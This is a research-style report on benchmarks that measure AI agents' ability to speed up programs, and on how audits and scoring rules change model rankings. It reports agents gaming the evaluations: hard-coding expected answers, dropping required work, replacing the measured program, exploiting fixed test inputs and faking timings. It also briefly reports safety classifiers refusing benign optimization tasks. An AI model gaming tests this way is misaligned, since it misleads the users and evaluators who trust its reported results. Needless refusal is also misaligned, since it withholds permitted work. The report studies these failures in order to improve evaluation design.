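PERFOPT-Bench shows what can happen when the task doesn't state this boundary. It has 12 tasks, each a working C program of 11,000 to 300,000 lines with deliberate inefficiencies. Seven agents, built from five models and three harnesses, attempted each task once. They saw a problem report, the code and a test script, but not the reference solution or the final test's inputs. Hidden tests then checked the outputs, an automatic screen flagged suspicious results, and a performance expert examined the code and the record of the agent's work.

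Cui and colleagues list seven invalid results among the 84 pairings of agent and task. Their recorded speedups included 108, 110 and 493, while the largest speedup that passed the audit was 23.5. The agents had supplied expected answers without doing the work, dropped part of what a function was supposed to do, or replaced the program the evaluator meant to measure. In a representative case, the agent studied how the test used the program and fitted the code to that use, without changing the test.

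The researchers discarded the invalid results and gave the agents a clearer task contract. Under this contract, the program must not depend on prepared answers or on details of the measurement, and the final test might use different data. The agents then produced valid results for six of the seven cases, but not for the seventh, a climate model.

Two of the reruns show the benefit of repeating such a task instead of scoring it as zero. GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness and Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode had taken the same kind of shortcut on a program that solves systems of equations. Under the clearer contract, GPT-5.5 made the program 13.1 times as fast, while Kimi K2.6 achieved no speedup (0.99 times as fast). The invalid results had hidden this large difference in ability, and scoring both as zero would also have hidden it.

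Six of the seven cases came from the two agents that used GPT-5.5, and one from Kimi K2.6. Cui and colleagues found no comparable behaviour in the records they examined for GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They present this as an observation from a limited audit, not a measured rate. One person reviewed the suspicious cases, and each agent had only one run per task. The audit also concentrated on extreme speedups, so it could easily have missed a shortcut that made a program twice as fast. The affected agents also got a second attempt with better instructions, which the others apparently did not get. No agent had the best result on more than four tasks, so a few repeated runs could affect the ranking.

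### Invalid optimizations in GSO

Shetty and Jain (2025) searched for invalid optimizations in GSO more systematically. They gave GPT-5 each agent's patch, the reference patch, the tests and a list of criteria, asked for several independent verdicts, and took the majority. They tuned this detector by manually checking hundreds of flagged patches. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were invalid. The correctness tests caught some of these, but 18% of all attempts were invalid and still passed. For some reasoning models, such as o3, this share reached 30%.

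The effect on GSO's scores was much smaller, because a patch also needs at least 95% of the human speedup and most of the shortcuts weren't fast enough. A benchmark that counted any speedup as a success would have accepted far more of these patches. On GSO, between 1% and 5% of attempts were invalid but still cleared the threshold, or about one to five of the 102 tasks. That was enough to move o3 from second place to sixth. The GSO leaderboard now offers an adjusted score that penalizes the patches its detector flags.

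These figures come from 2025 models and a detector with no published error rate. Because the detector compares each patch with the human developer's, it might reject a valid optimization that looks unusual. One published case is debatable. GPT-5 had to speed up NumPy's exponential function, and its patch calculated the answers for all 65,536 possible half-precision numbers once and looked them up after that. The detector's developers call this gaming because it helps only one number format with default settings, whereas the human developer improved the built-in function itself. But the table covers every number in that format, and programmers have used lookup tables for decades. For someone who works with half-precision numbers, the patch looks more like a clumsy specialization than an exploit.

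### Corrected speedups on graphics processors

Some of the most inflated claims concern kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI claimed that its agent made kernels 10 to 100 times as fast. It later apologized for overlooking exploits in its evaluation and began revising its results, according to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

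KernelBench's fixed test inputs inflated its correctness scores, and its standard evaluation also overstated speedups. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that under the standard evaluation, GPT-5.5's kernels were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch, the baseline software library. After two corrections, they were only 0.88 times as fast, and none of the seven models tested beat PyTorch on average.

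One correction made the baseline fairer. Recent NVIDIA chips have a faster mode for multiplying matrices, which a PyTorch user can switch on with a single setting, but the original benchmark left it off. The other correction added hidden inputs with larger, smaller and negative numbers, because the original test values were all between 0 and 1. One GPT-5.5 kernel had appeared 374 times as fast as the baseline but was correct only for non-negative numbers.

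The fairer baseline accounted for most of the correction. On chains of several operations, that baseline alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden inputs then lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden inputs had a larger effect on single operations than on chains, cutting the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before the fairer baseline lowered it to 0.90. So a benchmark can badly overstate speedups even if no agent exploits it.

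Zhang and colleagues changed the values in the arrays but kept their shapes, because they consider code written for one shape a legitimate optimization. In the KernelBench audit discussed at the start, Zhu and colleagues had counted kernels that fail on other shapes as wrong. Both positions are reasonable, because KernelBench's tasks don't specify how the kernel will be used. A company that runs one language model with fixed array sizes loses nothing by using a kernel that works only for those sizes, while the developer of a general library couldn't use it.

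### Caching, a direct solver and lower precision

A benchmark that repeats the same input can overstate how much caching speeds up a program. Suppose shrinking a photograph takes 200 milliseconds and fetching a stored thumbnail takes 1 millisecond. If the benchmark times the same photograph 100 times, the average falls to about 3 milliseconds, a 67-fold speedup. In a shop where nine out of ten requests are repeats, the average is about 21 milliseconds, a speedup of between nine and ten times. A photographer who shrinks every picture once gains nothing. The cache is a legitimate specialization for the shop, but the benchmark overstates the speedup even there, because the evaluator repeated the photograph only to get a steadier timing.

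*Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports speedups of more than 1,000 times that came from reusing outputs in this way and would have disappeared in practice. In a less extreme case from SWE-fficiency, an agent working on Matplotlib, a charting library, stored the calculation for the last angle of rotation. This helps programs that keep rotating by the same angle, whereas the human developer's change made every rotation faster.

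The equations in Accelerate Bench's HPCG-derived task are regular enough to solve directly. Liu and colleagues count direct solvers as legitimate because the task is meant to measure whether agents find and use this kind of structure. The definition supports their view, because the structure is part of the stated problem and the final timing uses private inputs that the agent hasn't seen. A direct solver would defeat the purpose of the official HPCG benchmark, which compares supercomputers by having them run a prescribed method.

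**Dropping precision within the stated tolerance.** The HPCG-derived task allows an absolute error of at most 10⁻⁸. Single-precision numbers have only about seven significant digits, so a solver that used only single precision would probably fail. A solver could instead use the standard technique of doing most of the computation in single precision and then correcting the result in double precision until the error is small enough. The user would still get the accuracy specified in the contract.

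A faster program is harder to judge when the benchmark's error tolerance doesn't reflect what users need. Suppose a designer allows errors of one part in 1,000 to be safe, while the original program is accurate to one part in a million. A faster program with errors of one part in 2,000 passes, but its users lose accuracy they may have relied on.

One remedy is to derive the tolerance from the reference program. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of kernel tasks from NVIDIA, does this by running each reference program repeatedly. Lower precision isn't always a loss to users, though. Zhang and colleagues switch their own baseline to a less precise mode because people normally run PyTorch that way. A designer can avoid disputes by stating whether the task fixes the number format or only the permitted error.

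### Does the gain survive new inputs?

Cui and colleagues propose a test for telling the two apart. A real optimization should bring a similar benefit when the evaluator replaces the benchmark's data with equivalent data. The shop's fast loop passes because it works equally well on new photographs of the same size, while the stored thumbnails fail. An evaluator can run the test automatically, without judging what the agent intended.

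The test is too strict for a program that has only one workload. A weather service might run the same model on the same grid every day, and code tuned to that grid could save it hours even if the gain vanished on any other grid. Cui and colleagues accept this, and say a benchmark's designers have to decide whether it measures performance on one workload or on a family of them. The test also undervalues a useful cache if the new inputs never repeat.

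Testing on new inputs can miss errors when those inputs share an incidental property with the old ones. For example, new random numbers between 0 and 1 would never have exposed the kernels that fail on negative numbers. In GSO, a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked only three entries of a list to decide whether the whole list was consecutive, so it returned the wrong rows for some lists. Random lists almost never trigger this error, so a thousand new ones might not reveal it. To find it, someone would have to read the code or design an input that triggers it.

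New inputs also can't expose a false speedup that doesn't depend on the inputs. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes a model that, during training, appeared to make programs 18 times as fast while the calculation took as long as before. The error was in the timing, so it would have appeared with any data. Raising the number of cores in Anthropic's take-home exercise would likewise improve the measured result on every input. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests kernels for Ascend processors, therefore gives a program credit only if the evaluator can also attribute the measured time to the submitted code.

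Comparing a program's running time with the shortest time physically possible on the hardware can reveal some of these errors. Lin and colleagues calculate this limit for each task from the number of operations and the amount of data the hardware has to move. They use the limit mainly for scoring, but a program that appears to beat it has almost certainly skipped some work or done some outside the timed period, unless the limit was miscalculated.

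*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested ways to detect cheating on programming tasks designed to be easy to cheat on. A language model that read the solutions detected clear cases well, while extra hidden tests improved detection only slightly. These tasks were pass-or-fail, so the two methods could compare differently on tasks that measure speed.

Whether new inputs are "equivalent" depends on the user the benchmark has in mind:

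| Program | Keep the same | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbnails for an online shop | Image size and share of repeated requests | The photographs |
| HPCG-derived solver | Structure of the matrix | The values to solve for |
| Kernel for one language model | Shapes of the arrays | The numbers, including their sign and size |
| General-purpose library | Documented behaviour | Shapes, data types and values |

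The designer has to make this choice before creating the hidden inputs, and can tell the agent what will stay the same without revealing the data. Without that information, two equally good agents could get very different scores because one guessed that the array shapes would stay fixed and the other wrote code for any shape. Before releasing their benchmark, Lin and colleagues ran an optimizing agent on every candidate problem and removed those in which it could gain speed by exploiting an ambiguity in the description. Even so, they flagged 14.5% of the agent's submissions on the 235 released problems as attempts to game the evaluation.

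## How scoring rules change the ranking of models

Even if every patch is valid and every timing is accurate, two reasonable scoring rules can put the same agents in opposite order.

### Four scoring rules

GSO counts how often an agent reaches the speed of the human developer:

score = tasks with correct code and a speedup ratio of at least 0.95 ÷ all tasks

The GSO threshold is 95%, according to both the formal definition in the GSO paper and the GSO leaderboard. Shetty and colleagues write in several places that a patch must match or exceed the human one, and Chen and colleagues describe the rule the same way, but that would make the threshold 100%.

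A GSO task can have several performance tests. Shetty and colleagues combine the ratios from these tests using the harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of 1/s, where s is the ratio on each test. They chose it because a huge speedup on one test can't hide a slowdown on another as easily as it can with the geometric mean. If a patch runs one test at 1,000 times the speed and another at a tenth of the speed, the geometric mean is 10 but the harmonic mean is 0.2. Milder slowdowns can still be hidden, as Liu and colleagues point out, because speedups of 1,000 and 0.75 have a harmonic mean of about 1.5.

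SWE-fficiency uses the harmonic mean across tasks:

score = N / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/r_N)

Here N is the number of tasks and r is the speedup ratio on each, with a floor of 0.001. If a patch fails the tests, the benchmark treats the program as unchanged, so r is 1 divided by the reference patch's speedup. A score of 1 means the agent matched the human developers overall.

Accelerate Bench has no reference patches, so its score is the average share of the baseline's running time that the agent saved:

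score = average of (1 − new time ÷ baseline time)

Programs that are incorrect or slower get zero. A program earns 0.5 if it runs twice as fast, 0.9 if it runs ten times as fast, and 0.99 if it runs 100 times as fast.

Liu and colleagues also report the geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product of all N speedups, with failures counted as a speedup of 1. Every doubling affects this mean equally, whether a program goes from 1 to 2 times its original speed or from 50 to 100. The choice of reference can't change a ranking by geometric mean, because a new reference divides all agents' speedups on a given task by the same number, which changes every agent's mean by the same factor.

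### Two agents and 100 tasks

Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which is to speed up a different program. The reference patches make 99 of the programs four times as fast and the last one 1,000 times as fast. Agent A matches the reference speedup on the 99 programs and breaks the last one. Agent B reaches half the reference speedup on all 100.

| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B | Leader |
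|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks at reference speed (GSO) | 99% | 0% | A |
| Harmonic mean of speedup ratios (SWE-fficiency) | 0.091 | 0.5 | B |
| Average time saved (Accelerate Bench) | 74.3% | 50.5% | A |
| Geometric mean of speedups | 3.94 | 2.11 | A |

SWE-fficiency's rule divides the number of tasks, here 100, by a sum to which each task contributes. Each of A's 99 successes adds 1 to the sum and its one failure adds 1,000, so A scores 100/1,099 = 0.091. Each of B's tasks adds 2, so B scores 100/200 = 0.5. The one failure makes up 91% of A's sum.

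A's rank therefore depends on how large a speedup the human developer achieved on the task that A failed. If this reference speedup had been 50 instead of 1,000, A would have scored 100/149 = 0.67 and beaten B. The two agents would tie at a reference speedup of 101.

In practice, the harmonic mean can reflect total running time. Suppose a user has 100 programs that each take 1 second with the human reference patches. Running them all takes 100 seconds with those patches, 200 seconds with B's, and 1,099 seconds with A's, because the last program still needs 1,000 seconds, so this user should choose B.

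Another user might have 100 programs that each took 1 second before anyone optimized them. The programs would take about 26 seconds in total with A's patches and about 50 with B's, so this user should choose A. Accelerate Bench's rule fits this user. Liu and colleagues show that ranking agents by average time saved gives the same order as ranking them by the harmonic mean of their speedups over the baseline. SWE-fficiency and Accelerate Bench therefore use the same kind of average, but Accelerate Bench treats all tasks as if they took equally long before optimization, while SWE-fficiency treats them as if they took equally long after the human developer optimized them.

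### Eight agents on two leaderboards

Chen and colleagues compared the scoring rules on real results. By the end of April 2026, eight agents were on the public leaderboards of both GSO and SWE-fficiency. Each combined a different model with OpenHands, an open-source harness. The last two columns of the table use SWE-fficiency's tasks.

| Model | GSO | SWE-fficiency | SWE-fficiency with a floor of 0.5 | Tasks faster than the reference patch, out of 498 |
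|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1st (41.2%) | 3rd (0.155) | 1st (0.952) | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2nd (27.5%) | 4th (0.148) | 2nd (0.944) | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3rd (26.5%) | 1st (0.225) | 3rd (0.904) | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4th (18.6%) | 7th (0.102) | 4th (0.888) | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5th (14.7%) | 5th (0.116) | 7th (0.767) | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6th (9.8%) | 6th (0.106) | 6th (0.818) | 185 |
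| GPT-5 | 7th (6.9%) | 2nd (0.157) | 5th (0.867) | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8th (3.9%) | 8th (0.031) | 8th (0.613) | 38 |

For eight agents, the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards rank 9 of the 28 possible pairs in opposite order. GPT-5's rank changes the most, from seventh on GSO to second on SWE-fficiency.

Chen and colleagues calculated how much each task contributes to the denominator of an agent's SWE-fficiency score, which is a harmonic mean of speedup ratios. An agent's ten worst tasks, 2% of the benchmark, account for 58.5% to 82.8% of the denominator, depending on the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 had a speedup ratio of 0.00134 on one task, and that task accounts for 33.6% of its denominator. Without that task, its score would rise from 0.225 to about 0.34.

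A few such tasks can also make an agent look much weaker than it usually is. GPT-5.2's median speedup ratio is 1.004, so on a typical task it matched the human developer. Ma and colleagues report that it beat the developer on 52% of the tasks and failed the tests on 11%. Yet its score is 0.148, which suggests that its speedups are about a seventh of the developers'.

Chen and colleagues then raised the floor from the official 0.001 to 0.5 to balance the largest penalty against the largest reward. A task adds 1 to the sum if the agent's patch matches the reference patch and almost 0 if it is vastly faster, so beating the reference can lower the sum by at most 1. Doing badly on a task can raise the sum by up to 999 with the official floor, but by only 1 with a floor of 0.5.

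This change moved six of the eight agents from their places in the official SWE-fficiency ranking and reversed the order of 8 of the 28 pairs. The new ranking is much closer to GSO's. It has the same top four agents as GSO and puts only 3 pairs in the opposite order, compared with 9 for the official ranking.

Chen and colleagues don't recommend 0.5 as the floor. With that floor, Agent B from the example would still score 0.5, but so would an agent that broke all 100 programs. A higher floor stops a few tasks from dominating the score, but it also removes the distinction between a modest speedup and none.

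### Disagreement under a single rule

The scoring rule explains only part of the disagreement between the leaderboards. When Chen and colleagues rescored SWE-fficiency's results by the share of tasks at reference speed, 6 of the 28 pairs of models were still in the opposite order from GSO. They apparently used a threshold of 100%, since the table's last column also shows 6 reversals. Under this rule, GPT-5 drops to fourth on SWE-fficiency, still three places above its GSO rank.

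Some of the remaining reversals come from near ties. GPT-5.2 beats Claude Opus 4.6 by one task out of 498 on SWE-fficiency, while Opus 4.6 is well ahead on GSO. The benchmarks also test different things. About 60% of GSO's tasks require changes outside Python, while most of SWE-fficiency's changes are in Python or Cython, a closely related language. An agent that handles low-level code well could therefore rank higher on GSO under any scoring rule.

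Scoring both benchmarks with SWE-fficiency's rule made their rankings agree less, with 11 pairs in opposite order. We would expect this if a few tasks dominate each score, because an agent's ten worst tasks on one benchmark do little to predict its ten worst on another.

### SWE-fficiency's reasons for its rule

Ma and colleagues chose speedup ratios because the share of solved tasks doesn't distinguish between agents when they are all so weak that they score near 0% or so strong that they score near 100%. A speedup ratio can keep rising after agents overtake the human developers. They used the harmonic mean because research on computer performance recommends it for averaging speedups, and added the floor so that ratios near zero wouldn't dominate the score.

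The argument against a share of solved tasks is sound, since GSO's score doesn't change if an agent doubles the human speedup. But the harmonic mean rises only slightly for such work. An agent that matches the reference patch on 99 tasks and is ten times as fast as the patch on one scores 100/99.1 = 1.009. If it reaches only a tenth of the reference speedup on that task, it scores 100/109 = 0.917. The loss is about nine times as large as the gain.

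The floor is clearly too low for its purpose. An agent that matched the reference patch on 497 tasks and hit the floor on one would score 498/1,497 = 0.33. An agent can hit the floor without doing unusually bad work. The reference patch for one program speeds it up by a factor of about 249,000, the largest speedup in the benchmark, so an agent that leaves that program unchanged gets the full penalty.

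Chen and colleagues acknowledge that severe penalties for bad results can still be appropriate. A company that merges patches automatically may care more about avoiding disasters than about average gains. But SWE-fficiency's rule, which isn't designed to find disasters, penalizes an agent most for missing a large speedup that the human developer found, even if the agent did no harm.

Broken code can lower an agent's score very little. Suppose the reference speedup is 1.25. A patch that fails the tests is scored as if it left the speed unchanged, so it gets 1/1.25 = 0.8. A correct patch that makes the program run at 0.8 times its original speed gets 0.8/1.25 = 0.64. This scoring makes sense if the team rejects the broken patch and keeps the old program. If users rely on the agent to work unsupervised, it should probably lose more for breaking the program than for slowing it down.

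### How the threshold makes a benchmark look solved

In GSO's original experiments, Claude 4.0 produced correct code on 70% of the tasks, but its code reached 95% of the speed of the human solution on fewer than 5%. The GSO leaderboard calls this speed threshold "a knob for difficulty". With a threshold of zero, even a patch that changes nothing counts as a success.

Chen and colleagues found a similar contrast among newer agents. They used the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks whose reference patches passed every replay on four types of machine. For each task, they checked whether any of ten public submissions reached a given level.

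| Requirement | Tasks where at least one submission met it |
|---|---|
| Passes the tests | 450 of 450 |
| Also faster than the baseline | 449 of 450 (99.8%) |
| Also at least as fast as the reference patch | 384 of 450 (85.3%) |

These benchmarks could be considered solved if any speedup counts as success, but 66 tasks remain if success requires human-level speed. On those tasks, the best submission reached a median of 85.3% of the reference speedup in GSO and 87.9% in SWE-fficiency. It reached at least 90% on 27 of the 66, so a 90% threshold would raise the solved share to at least 91%.

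These figures overstate what a single agent can do, because they take the best of ten submissions on every task. No single agent in the earlier comparison beat the reference patch on more than 52% of SWE-fficiency's tasks. Choosing the fastest of ten also favours patches that happened to run fast when they were timed. The result matters more for the future of the benchmarks, which can hardly distinguish between teams that combine several agents when the threshold is low.

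The agents often had a suitable idea but didn't take it far enough, so the remaining gap isn't mainly due to choosing the wrong method. Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.5 sort the best agent patches and the reference patches into broad categories, such as better algorithms or better use of memory. In 32 of the 66 tasks, both patches fell into the same category, but the agent's was slower.

### Time saved or geometric mean

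On Accelerate Bench, which agent ranks first depends on whether agents are scored by average time saved or by the geometric mean. Each of the last three columns gives the share of the 32 tasks on which the agent's program was correct and faster by at least the column's threshold.

| Model | Time saved | Geometric mean | 1.25 times | 2 times | 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.4% | 3.83 | 100% | 72% | 34% |
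| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.4% | 3.94 | 84% | 69% | 34% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 49.2% | 2.42 | 78% | 50% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.2% | 2.40 | 75% | 53% | 13% |
| Hy4-Preview | 45.2% | 2.31 | 72% | 50% | 19% |
| Hy4 | 45.0% | 2.41 | 75% | 47% | 16% |
| Kimi K3 | 42.5% | 2.47 | 69% | 41% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 40.1% | 2.28 | 66% | 34% | 19% |
| GLM-5.3 | 39.7% | 2.20 | 66% | 41% | 13% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 39.3% | 2.20 | 69% | 34% | 16% |
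| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 37.9% | 2.19 | 63% | 34% | 9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 37.9% | 1.92 | 75% | 25% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 34.1% | 1.92 | 56% | 34% | 6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.0% | 1.98 | 47% | 38% | 13% |
| Grok 4.6 | 33.9% | 2.13 | 50% | 34% | 9% |
| Hy3 | 25.5% | 1.76 | 38% | 28% | 13% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first by average time saved. Ranking by geometric mean speedup instead puts Claude Opus 5.5 first and moves Kimi K3 from seventh to third, because large speedups count for more in the geometric mean. Suppose one agent makes two programs twice as fast, while another leaves the first unchanged and makes the second nine times as fast. The first agent saves more time on average (50% versus 44%), but the second has the higher geometric mean (3 versus 2). Sonnet 5.5 is like the first agent, with a useful speedup on all 32 tasks. Opus 5.5 succeeded on fewer tasks but had more speedups of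 at least ten times.

Opus 5.5's score also depends on how the evaluator treats refusals. On three tasks, the provider's safety system stopped the agent because it classified the work as cybersecurity or biology. One of the three was speeding up an astronomy program. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures. Opus 5.5 would score 65.6% if the three tasks were excluded, and 65.2% if Sonnet 5.5's results on them were used instead. Either change would shrink Sonnet 5.5's lead in time saved from 8 points to about 2. Counting the runs as failures is fair if the user would get no program at all. But Claude Code, the harness in these runs, normally passes such requests to an older Claude model, and the researchers' setup prevented this. Some other evaluators accept the older model's answer.

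GPT-6.1 Terra's rank depends on the speedup threshold. It ties for fourth place in speedups of at least 1.25 times, comes last of 16 agents at 2 times, and ties for fourth again at 5 times. All its programs were correct, and most of its gains were small. A leaderboard that reported only one of these thresholds could make it look like one of the better agents or the worst.

Changing the scoring rule usually does not reverse large differences between agents. Liu and colleagues rescored the results of 12 agents on an earlier version of the benchmark with seven rules, including average time saved and several based on the logarithm of the speedup. GPT-6 Astra came first under six of them. Hy4-Preview came first under the seventh, the logarithm without an upper limit, which gives the same order as the geometric mean. All the other reversals involved agents whose original scores were within 2 points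 of each other.

Changing the reference had a larger effect. In another test, Liu and colleagues compared each program with the fastest one any agent had written for the task and took the harmonic mean, much as SWE-fficiency does with human patches. Kimi K3 had saved about twice as much time as Hy3 (19.0% to 9.8%), but it now scored about half as high (0.21 to 0.39) and came last. It had failed the HPCG-derived task, where the fastest program ran 89 times as fast as the baseline. That task accounts for about 59% of the sum of reciprocals used to calculate Kimi K3's harmonic mean.

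### An average over fewer tasks

Cui and colleagues summarize results on the 12 tasks of PERFOPT-Bench in two ways. They count the tasks on which each agent had the largest speedup, splitting ties, and they calculate each agent's geometric mean speedup over the tasks on which it had a valid result. The last column of this table, calculated from their results on each task, treats a missing result as a speedup of 1 instead of leaving it out.

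| Agent | Tasks won | Valid results | Geometric mean of valid results | Geometric mean with missing results as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in OpenCode | 0 | 10 | 9.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenCode | 4 | 11 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 4 | 12 | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenCode | 2.5 | 12 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 1.5 | 12 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenCode | 0 | 12 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
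| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenCode | 0 | 12 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

GLM-5.1 has the highest geometric mean even though it didn't win a single task. An agent can do this by coming a close second on every task, but here the missing results matter more. GLM-5.1 has no valid result on two tasks where the other six agents achieved speedups of only 1.02 to 2.29, and leaving those tasks out raised its average. On the nine tasks that GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.5 in OpenCode both completed, GPT-5.5's geometric mean is 13.7 and GLM-5.1's is 9.8.

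Cui and colleagues warn that GLM-5.1's average isn't directly comparable with the others. Counting missing results as a speedup of 1, as Accelerate Bench does with failures, moves GLM-5.1 from first place to fourth. This rule treats a failure as if the user had kept the old program, and it stops a model from raising its average by failing a task that offers only a small speedup.

How missing results are scored also affects which harness looks better for GPT-5.5. OpenCode is missing one result because the audit rejected its climate-model shortcut. OpenCode leads Codex 9.2 to 8.2 in the published averages, which leave that result out, but Codex leads 8.2 to 7.7 if it counts as 1.

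### Are these rankings of models?

These leaderboards rank agents, which are models running in a harness, though people often read them as rankings of models. Cui and colleagues tested two models in two harnesses each and concluded that a harness can change what the same model achieves. On a text-processing task, Claude Opus 4.7 made the program 23.5 times as fast in OpenCode but only 1.04 times as fast in Claude Code. On an image-processing task, it did better in Claude Code, making the program 10.7 times as fast, compared with 4.3 times in OpenCode.

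These differences largely cancel out over 12 tasks, and the averages depend heavily on single results. Without the text-processing task, Claude Code would lead OpenCode 7.9 to 6.7 instead of trailing 6.7 to 7.4. For GPT-5.5, one data-engine task accounts for most of OpenCode's lead on the 11 tasks both agents completed. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 1.4 (9.2 vs. 7.8) to 0.4 (9.0 vs. 8.6).

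Each agent ran only once per task in this comparison, so some of the difference between harnesses may be luck. A side experiment by Cui and colleagues suggests that luck can produce differences just as large. To test whether a second session could improve on the first, they had two agents restart two of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code had made the data-engine program 23.2 times as fast in the main comparison, but only 1.65 and 2.39 times as fast in its two new first sessions. The conditions may have differed somewhat, but results for the same model in the same harness varied about tenfold, so one run per task can't show how much the harness contributed.

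The choice of model does seem to affect scores in PERFOPT-Bench. When every model runs in the OpenCode harness, the published averages range from 3.1 for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 9.9 for GLM-5.1, with GPT-5.5 at 9.2. Changing the harness moved the averages of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 by less than 20%. A gap as large as the one between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 is therefore probably due to the models, at least in OpenCode. The order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 is less certain.

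The eight agents tested on both GSO and SWE-fficiency all used OpenHands, so their rankings come closer to a comparison of models, though the order could change in another harness. On Accelerate Bench, the three GPT models ran in Codex and the other 13 in Claude Code, so the 18-point gap between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol reflects differences in both model and harness. Sonnet 5.5 also ran in its own maker's harness, while Kimi K3 and Grok 4.6 ran in a competitor's.

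Grok 4.6 ranked seventh of 12 on the earlier version of Accelerate Bench, where it used its maker's harness, Grok Build, and fifteenth of 16 on the new version, where it used Claude Code. Liu and colleagues also changed the tasks and the machines between versions and advise against comparing the two, so the drop can't be attributed to the harness.

To rank models separately from harnesses, an evaluator would have to run every model in every harness several times. PERFOPT-Bench covers 7 of the 15 combinations of its five models and three harnesses. Running all 15 three times on each of the 12 tasks would take 540 sessions instead of 84. A team that has already chosen its harness only needs to compare the models in that harness.
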